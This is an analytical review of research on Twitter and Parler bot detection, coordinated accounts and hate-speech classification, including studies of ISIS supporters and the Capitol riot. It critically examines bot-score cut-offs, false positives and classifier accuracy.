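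BotHunter might detect some of these operators, because its training data include human-run accounts of the Internet Research Agency. Magelinski and colleagues' method seems better suited to finding them, since operators who share a script and a schedule may well use the same hashtags within minutes of each other. The method would still miss operators who vary their wording and timing.

The hierarchy that Ong and Cabañes found is also invisible in Twitter data, because a strategist can give instructions in an office or by private message and never interact with the fake accounts in public. When Uyheng calls hateful groups "hierarchical", he is describing how their public interactions are arranged, which may be unrelated to who gives the orders. Interviews reveal how the work is done, but they can't establish what share of hateful tweets came from paid accounts.

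### How did the group find ISIS supporters?

Carley's group was studying extremists before it studied hate speech. Benigni, Joseph and Carley (2017), in *Online extremism and the communities that sustain it*, set out to find the Twitter community that supported the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist organisation that then controlled parts of Iraq and Syria. They proceeded in four steps:

1. **Collecting accounts.** In November 2014 they took five known ISIS propagandists and downloaded the 1,345 accounts that these five followed, then everyone those accounts followed. This produced 119,156 profiles and about 862 million tweets, most of them from people with no visible connection to ISIS.
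2. **Clustering.** They grouped the accounts by who mentioned whom, with an older relative of the Leiden algorithm. All five propagandists landed in two clusters. By the following spring, 41% of the accounts in one and 21% in the other had been suspended or deleted, compared with at most 5% in any other cluster.
3. **Removing official accounts.** ISIS supporters often mention politicians and news outlets, which makes these look like part of the community. A random forest identified 7,140 such accounts in addition to those the team already knew.
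4. **Classifying the rest.** They trained a second program on 5,126 suspended or deleted accounts from the two clusters, as examples of supporters, and on 10,000 active accounts as examples of non-supporters. It used account age, follower counts, network position and shared hashtags, and it found 18,335 more supporters.

Benigni and colleagues describe the result as a community of over 22,000 accounts. "Support" here ranges from fighting and recruiting to merely retweeting propaganda, because the team treated a retweet as an endorsement.

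The classifier was 96% accurate at separating suspended accounts from active ones in the training data, compared with 87% and 84% for versions based on two earlier methods. But Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, and some of the active accounts may have belonged to supporters whom Twitter had not yet found. Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy for real ISIS supporters could be lower. They also checked a sample by hand and consulted native speakers. When they checked suspensions again in January 2017, Twitter had removed 39% of the predicted supporters but only 7% of the predicted non-supporters. This is good evidence that the method found a community with many extremists in it, but weaker evidence that any particular account belonged to one.

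The team expects more than 900 false labels, about 4% of 22,000. They call this 4% a "false positive rate", but that term normally means the share of non-supporters who are wrongly labelled as supporters. Roughly 85,000 non-supporters remained after the official accounts were removed, so a 4% rate would produce about 3,400 false labels. The team recommends the method for studying groups and warns against acting on its output without other intelligence.

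Bots had a small but distinctive role. Benigni and colleagues found groups in which every account repeatedly mentioned all the others, along with one or more "parent" accounts. They suspect that propagandists used these groups to make the parents look popular. In another case, 100 accounts produced about 75,000 of the more than 100,000 uses of a religious hashtag. The hashtag is connected with an app that posts a mention of God every hour. The 100 accounts retweeted one another's Quran verses together with ISIS material from the battlefield.

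The group later found the same mutual mentioning among the American "alt-right" and activists of Ukraine's Euromaidan movement. This mentioning could change a promoted account's network scores by as much as 60%. Bots can make an account central, which also matters for the pandemic studies, where Uyheng and Carley treated centrality as a sign of influence.

Nothing in the method is specific to ISIS. Buchanan (2017), who reviewed the paper, asks in the commentary *Considering the ethics of big data research* what would change if the target were sympathisers of Black Lives Matter. Benigni and colleagues had already found that their classifiers routinely picked up activists for a variety of causes when they left hashtags out. They argue that governments could use the method ethically to design messages for people vulnerable to extremism, but that using it to gather intelligence may require stricter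 rules. Buchanan supported publication but doubts that people whose data are used in such a study have any real chance to consent.

### Coordination before the Capitol riot

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Many had used Parler, a social network popular with the American right. In *Coordinating Narratives and the Capitol Riots on Parler*, Ng, Cruickshank and Carley (2021) analysed 1.7 million posts from 290,000 users, nearly all written between 3 and 10 January.

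Ng and colleagues identified military, patriot and QAnon users by searching names for words such as "veteran", "patriot" and "qanon". These users were fewer than 5% of the accounts but wrote close to 10% of the posts. QAnon posts averaged about 39 reposts, compared with 13 for all posts on Parler. The researchers conclude that all three groups also received more impressions than average, meaning their posts appeared in more people's feeds. Their figures support this only for QAnon, whose posts averaged about 6,700 impressions, compared with 4,300 overall. Posts by the military group averaged 3,900 and those by the patriots 3,000.

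Parler users seldom reposted one another, so Ng and colleagues looked for coordination in the text of posts instead. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. They then linked each post to its roughly 20 closest matches and gave each link a strength between 0 and 1. To measure the tie between two users, they added up the strengths of the links between their posts. If two of Ann's posts match two of Bob's at 0.9 and 0.8, Ann and Bob have a tie of 1.7. The team kept only the unusually strong ties.

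The groups had recognisable themes. Patriot and military accounts disputed the electoral count, and QAnon accounts predicted a Trump victory and blamed left-wing infiltrators for the riot. One group called for freedom in French, and many of its user names ended with the name of a Canadian province. That naming pattern is fairly good evidence of a common organiser. The evidence is weaker for the other groups, because thousands of people who believed the election had been stolen would have written similar things that week without coordinating.

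Unlike Magelinski and colleagues' method, this one also doesn't account for time, so a post from Monday could match one from Friday. Because the tie is a sum, two people who post constantly about the same subject can have a strong tie even if they have never heard of each other. Ng and colleagues list timing as a subject for future work. They didn't measure automation or hate speech, so the study can't show whether bots helped to radicalise anyone before the riot.

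### Hate and inauthentic accounts on X

Researchers at the University of Southern California tracked hate speech and inauthentic accounts on Twitter, now called X, from January 2022 to June 2023, a period that includes Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Cohen reports in *A Platform Problem* that hate speech in English rose by 50%. Racist tweets rose by 42%, homophobic tweets by 30% and some transphobic slurs by 260%. Daily likes on hateful posts rose by 70% over the whole period, compared with 22% for a random selection of English-language tweets.

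The team searched for these posts with a list of hateful terms, then filtered out results that weren't inflammatory. To detect inauthentic accounts, they looked for groups that used similar hashtags or reposted at nearly the same times, much as Magelinski and colleagues did. These accounts' activity didn't fall significantly, and bots that promote cryptocurrency may have become more active.

Hate grew substantially while coordinated accounts remained active. These accounts may have amplified the hate, and Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, points out that they are able to. But at least some of the bot activity was cryptocurrency promotion, and weaker moderation could have let people post more slurs without help from bots. The researchers don't propose a cause. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much of the additional hate came from the coordinated accounts, which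 Cohen doesn't report.

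## How reliable are the bot and hate labels?

The number of bots counted in a dataset depends heavily on the cut-off researchers choose. Uyheng and Carley counted the bots in their election data at five cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Indonesia and the Philippines | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 37–38% | 59% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 27% | 25% |
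| 0.9 | 2–3% | 10% | 10% |

With a bot-score threshold of 0.8, about 25,000 of the 227,000 accounts in the Philippine data are labeled as bots. A threshold of 0.5 would label about 118,000, and a threshold of 0.9 fewer than 7,000. About 12% of the accounts score between 0.7 and 0.8, slightly more than score above 0.8, so adding 0.1 to every score would roughly double the number labeled as bots.

Carley's group has not settled on one cut-off score for labelling an account a bot. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Carley supervised, lists BotHunter studies that used 0.5 for Russian accounts in the 2016 US election, 0.6 to 0.8 for the 2019 Canadian election and 0.8 for online hate. The percentages of bots in these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

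### Were nearly half of the accounts discussing COVID-19 bots?

Uyheng and Carley's 2020 hate study put bots at about 15% of accounts, but a few months earlier the group had become known for a much higher figure. In May 2020 the American broadcaster NPR reported that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the coronavirus were likely bots, in a story republished as Michigan Public's *Researchers* (2020). Vice's *Nearly 50% of Twitter Accounts Talking about Coronavirus Might Be Bots* had made the same claim in April. An article quoted in Daring Fireball's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers* (2020) gave the share as 45 to 60%, compared with the 10 to 20% that Carley normally saw in elections and disasters. The hate study's 15% falls within that normal range.

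A lower cut-off could explain the difference. The group has sometimes used 0.5, and in the four elections, lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 multiplies the share of bots by 2.5 to 4.7. The same increase would raise 15% to between 38% and 71%. Carnegie Mellon's statement doesn't give a cut-off, so this is a guess. The datasets also differ, because the hate study covered only two national hashtags.

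The claim also changed from one report to the next. NPR's story begins with the share of accounts but later attributes about 45% of the tweets to bot-like accounts. These shares can differ widely. In the hate study, American bots were 14.9% of accounts but sent 26.3% of tweets. Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion* applied "nearly half" only to users discussing the end of lockdowns.

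The figure doesn't appear in the July 2020 version of Carnegie Mellon University's *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*, where the university wrote that bots made up 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000. It also attributed 66% of tweets about "reopening America" to possible humans with "bot assistants" and 34% to definite bots. These add up to 100%, which leaves no tweets for people without bot assistants, so the university may have meant shares of the bots' tweets only. Carley said in the same statement that bot activity was up to twice what her team had predicted from earlier events. Twice the usual 10 to 20% would be 20 to 40%, still less than half.

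Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, wrote that the company had "seen no evidence" for the claim, according to The New York Times' *Who's a Bot?* (2020). Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher who makes bots, looked for a paper with data and code and found none. Carley told the newspaper that another team had once taken her group's data and published first, and that she didn't want to violate Twitter's terms of service. She had shared early results because journalists and colleagues were asking. Her reasons for holding the data back are understandable, but without it outsiders couldn't check a figure that Hillary Clinton had already shared with 27.9 million followers.

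In *Bot or not* (2020), Twitter objected to outside bot detectors in general because they rely on public details that often mislead. A user name full of digits may be one that Twitter suggested, an account without a photo may belong to a dissident, and someone who tweets about the Super Bowl 100 times a day may just be a football fan. This criticism applies well to Tier 1 of BotHunter, which uses little more than a profile and one tweet. Twitter had more data than any outsider, but it had an interest in a low bot count, and its post contains no estimate of its own.

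The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also argued that the number of tweets people see matters more than the number bots send. Carley's comments on a later dispute support a similar view. After news reports that 30 to 49% of accounts tweeting about the George Floyd protests were bots, she told The New York Times that bots "in and of themselves are not nefarious". About 91% of the tweets supported the protests, bots barely changed that share, and many bots were just retweeting news or health agencies. Her comments were much milder than her remark in May that the COVID-19 activity looked like "a propaganda machine".

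### Do other measurements agree with BotHunter?

Uyheng and Carley compared BotHunter with Botometer, a similar program from Indiana University, on 1,000 accounts from each election, with 100 from each tenth of the BotHunter scale. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.27, so one program's score accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in the other's. Uyheng and Carley call the correlations weak but say they may be underestimates, because they ran Botometer more than a year later, when Twitter had suspended some likely bots.

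BotHunter tended to give lower scores, which the researchers take as a possible sign that it mislabels fewer people as bots. Lower scores could equally mean that it misses more bots. The correlations are so low that the two programs must often disagree about which accounts are automated.

Suspensions seem to offer better support for the bot scores. In Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, Twitter suspended a larger share of accounts with high bot scores, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.77. But Uyheng and Carley appear to have correlated the averages of ten score bands instead of individual accounts, which removes most of the variation. The p-values range from 0.006 to 0.12, so at least one of the three correlations is not statistically significant. In Taiwan, the correlation was slightly negative.

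Uyheng and Carley made a similar check in the hate study. Four months after they collected the tweets, Twitter had suspended about 6% of the American accounts and 5% of the Philippine ones. The suspended accounts had higher bot scores on average, but the published test statistics imply small differences. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen suspended account would outscore a randomly chosen active one about 54% of the time in the American data and 52% in the Philippine data, compared with 50% by chance. BotHunter was trained partly on suspended accounts, so even a strong link with suspension would be weak evidence that it detects automation.

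For a more direct test, Ng and Carley (2025), in *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots*, ran BotHunter on three collections of accounts that people had labelled by hand. It obtained F1 scores of 63%, 74% and 37%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, with recall, the share of bots that get flagged. Botometer scored 60%, 54% and 38%. Their new detector, Multilingual BotBuster, scored 79% to 88% on the English versions, but they had trained it on other accounts from the same three collections, which gave it an advantage.

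### How many of the "bots" are people?

Adrian Rauchfleisch of National Taiwan University and Jonas Kaiser of Harvard tested Botometer in their paper *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*. Kaiser told The New York Times that the tool was unreliable and performed worse when they followed accounts over time or used other languages. Botometer is a different program from BotHunter, but any detector that learns from labelled examples can fail on accounts unlike those examples.

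False positives matter most when bots are rare. Ng gives the figures needed to see this for BotBuster, a newer detector from Carley's group:

| | BotBuster's label: bot | BotBuster's label: human |
|---|---|---|
| Actually a bot | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Actually a human | 13.3% | 61.4% |

Half of the accounts that BotBuster flagged were therefore people. It labeled 74.4% of the accounts correctly, but labeling every account human would have been correct for 74.7%. Ng writes that the samples contained equal numbers of bots and humans, but these percentages imply that a quarter were bots. If only 10% of the accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the flagged accounts would be people.

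Michael Kreil, a data journalist in Berlin who later developed his criticism with the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz, went further in the summary of a 2019 talk, writing that the claim that social bots have influenced elections is plausible but has no scientific foundation. False positives alone don't prove that bots are harmless, since an unreliable detector is poor evidence either way. But Uyheng and Carley don't claim to have measured how bots affected anyone's thoughts or feelings, so Kreil's objection mostly doesn't apply to their election study.

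Uyheng and Carley cite Rauchfleisch and Kaiser and accept that a detector trained on old bots can't fully keep up with new ones. They describe the 0.8 cut-off as conservative and recommend using the whole range of scores instead of a yes-or-no label. A high cut-off reduces false positives but misses more bots. Using the whole range treats borderline accounts more fairly, but a football fan who always scores 0.9 would still be wrongly rated as a likely bot.

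Ng has since tested how stable BotHunter's labels are by collecting tweets from 5,000 accounts every day for 150 days. At a cut-off of 0.75, about 13% of the accounts switched between "bot" and "human". Ng considers this relatively stable and recommends a cut-off of 0.70, with at least 20 tweets or 10 days of tweets per account.

The older studies fall short of that advice. The American pandemic data had only about 7 tweets per account, the Philippine data had 15, and the election data had 3 to 6. Using a cutoff of 0.70 would also raise the share of bots in the Philippine election from 11% to 23%. Even a stable label can be wrong, because a detector can mislabel the same person every day.

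### Can the classifier tell hate from swearing?

Uyheng and Carley tested their hate classifier on English tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and compared it with simpler methods. They report two kinds of average F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Micro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in random order | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 |
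| Rule based on abusive words and identity terms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, which they chose | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Micro F1 here is the share of tweets the method labels correctly. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for hate, offensive and ordinary speech, with more weight for the more common classes. Randomly ordered labels score 0.63 because about 77% of the tweets are offensive speech. They would score 0.33 if the three classes were equally common. Only about 6% of the tweets are hate speech.

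A classifier can therefore score well on average without identifying any hateful tweets. Suppose that of 1,000 tweets, 60 are hateful, 770 are offensive and 170 are ordinary. A classifier labels every hateful tweet as offensive, but labels 710 of the offensive tweets and 140 of the ordinary ones correctly. Its micro F1 is 0.85 and its weighted F1 is about 0.83, so it matches the random forest.

The real classifier probably does better than that, because Uyheng and Carley used oversampling, which gives rare classes more weight in training. But they don't report its F1 score for hate speech alone, the most important number here. Twitter's suspensions provide little evidence that the labels are reliable. Suspended accounts had higher hate scores than other accounts in the Philippines, but there was no significant difference in the United States.

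The training labels are also a problem. In 2019, Davidson and two co-authors reported that classifiers trained on this and similar datasets labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. In Uyheng and Carley's American data, the accounts labelled most hateful used many racial terms, and some of these accounts may have belonged to Black users talking about race in their own dialect.

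Uyheng and Carley wanted a model they could inspect, partly because psychologists have linked the use of pronouns and absolutist words to states of mind. Counts of these words may help explain how people express hate as well as where it occurs. This is a reasonable argument for a study meant to describe hate speech. But a forest of up to 100 decision trees is hard to interpret, and being able to inspect the inputs doesn't make the predictions correct.

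### An English classifier in Tagalog and Cebuano

The published F1 scores don't measure accuracy on Philippine languages, because the test tweets were in English. If Netmapper's list of abusive words is less complete in Tagalog than in English, Tagalog tweets will seem less hateful than they are. This could explain the slightly lower average hate score in the Philippines.

Grammar may matter too. Tagalog distinguishes a "we" that includes the person addressed ("tayo") from one that excludes them ("kami"). This distinction could help a classifier recognise hostility between groups, but English training data don't contain it. Uyheng and Carley acknowledge that they assume their training data resemble the tweets they study, and suggest that later work assess the predictions qualitatively. Having Tagalog and Cebuano speakers label a few hundred of the collected tweets would be a good start.

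Errors in both scores also affect the finding that bots and hate are almost uncorrelated. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero. If each score had a correlation of 0.5 with what it is meant to measure, a true correlation of 0.2 between automation and hate would appear as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Errors that the two programs share could instead raise the correlation, for instance if the suspended accounts in BotHunter's training data lead it to give abusive people higher bot scores.

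### Are a fifth of accounts bots in every country?

Ng and Carley applied Multilingual BotBuster to 31 million accounts that tweeted about COVID-19 in 2021. At a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled about 20% of accounts in a typical country as bots, regardless of the country's population or economic output. BotHunter labelled more than half of the election accounts as bots at the same cut-off, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in both programs.

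Ng and Carley conclude that people in all countries are equally likely to create bots. False positives could also produce similar bot rates across countries. The original BotBuster labelled about 18% of the people in the test described above as bots. At that rate, it would label about 18% of accounts as bots in a country that had none. The multilingual version may make fewer such mistakes, but its F1 scores don't show how many.

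The share of bots varied much more by language. It was 59.5% among accounts writing in Thai, 37.5% in Latvian and 14.7% in English. To train the detector, the team used Google Translate to turn English tweets into Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They didn't test it on Thai or any Philippine language, so it may be more likely to mistake people who write in Thai for bots.

Ng and Carley's map also shows no bots in Thailand or Mexico. They explain such gaps partly by low use of X, yet they list more than 12 million users for each country. They located accounts by searching users' descriptions for place names, a method that may have missed many accounts.

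### Language models and lost data

Language models weaken some older signs of automation because they can write complex sentences and reword the same message for a thousand accounts. In the election study, Uyheng and Carley found that likely bots used simpler language, which they had expected because they associated sophisticated text with people. In 2020 Carley also looked for messages that seemed to be copied from one bot to another.

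Detectors may therefore have to rely more on data about the account, such as how often it posts. Ng's results are mixed on whether those data are more useful than text. In BotBuster, text had slightly more influence on the final score than numerical account data. But Tiny-BotBuster, which uses only data about accounts and their posts, had the highest accuracy of Ng's five detectors, at about 92%. The five detectors were tested on different data, so their accuracies don't show which kind of data is more useful.

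Ng also tried using language models as detectors. GPT-2 produced identical scores with six different prompts, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the question. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Checking any of these findings has become harder. In 2020 Twitter still described the data it supplied to outsiders as free, but Ng calls that data service "now-deprecated" and mentions the cost of paid access as an obstacle to bot detection. Even when access was free, Twitter's terms let a public archive of labelled bots share only account numbers, so other researchers had to download the tweets again. They cannot do this for accounts that Twitter has suspended or users have deleted. Anyone repeating the pandemic study from its account numbers would be missing at least the 5 to 6% that Twitter had suspended within four months.
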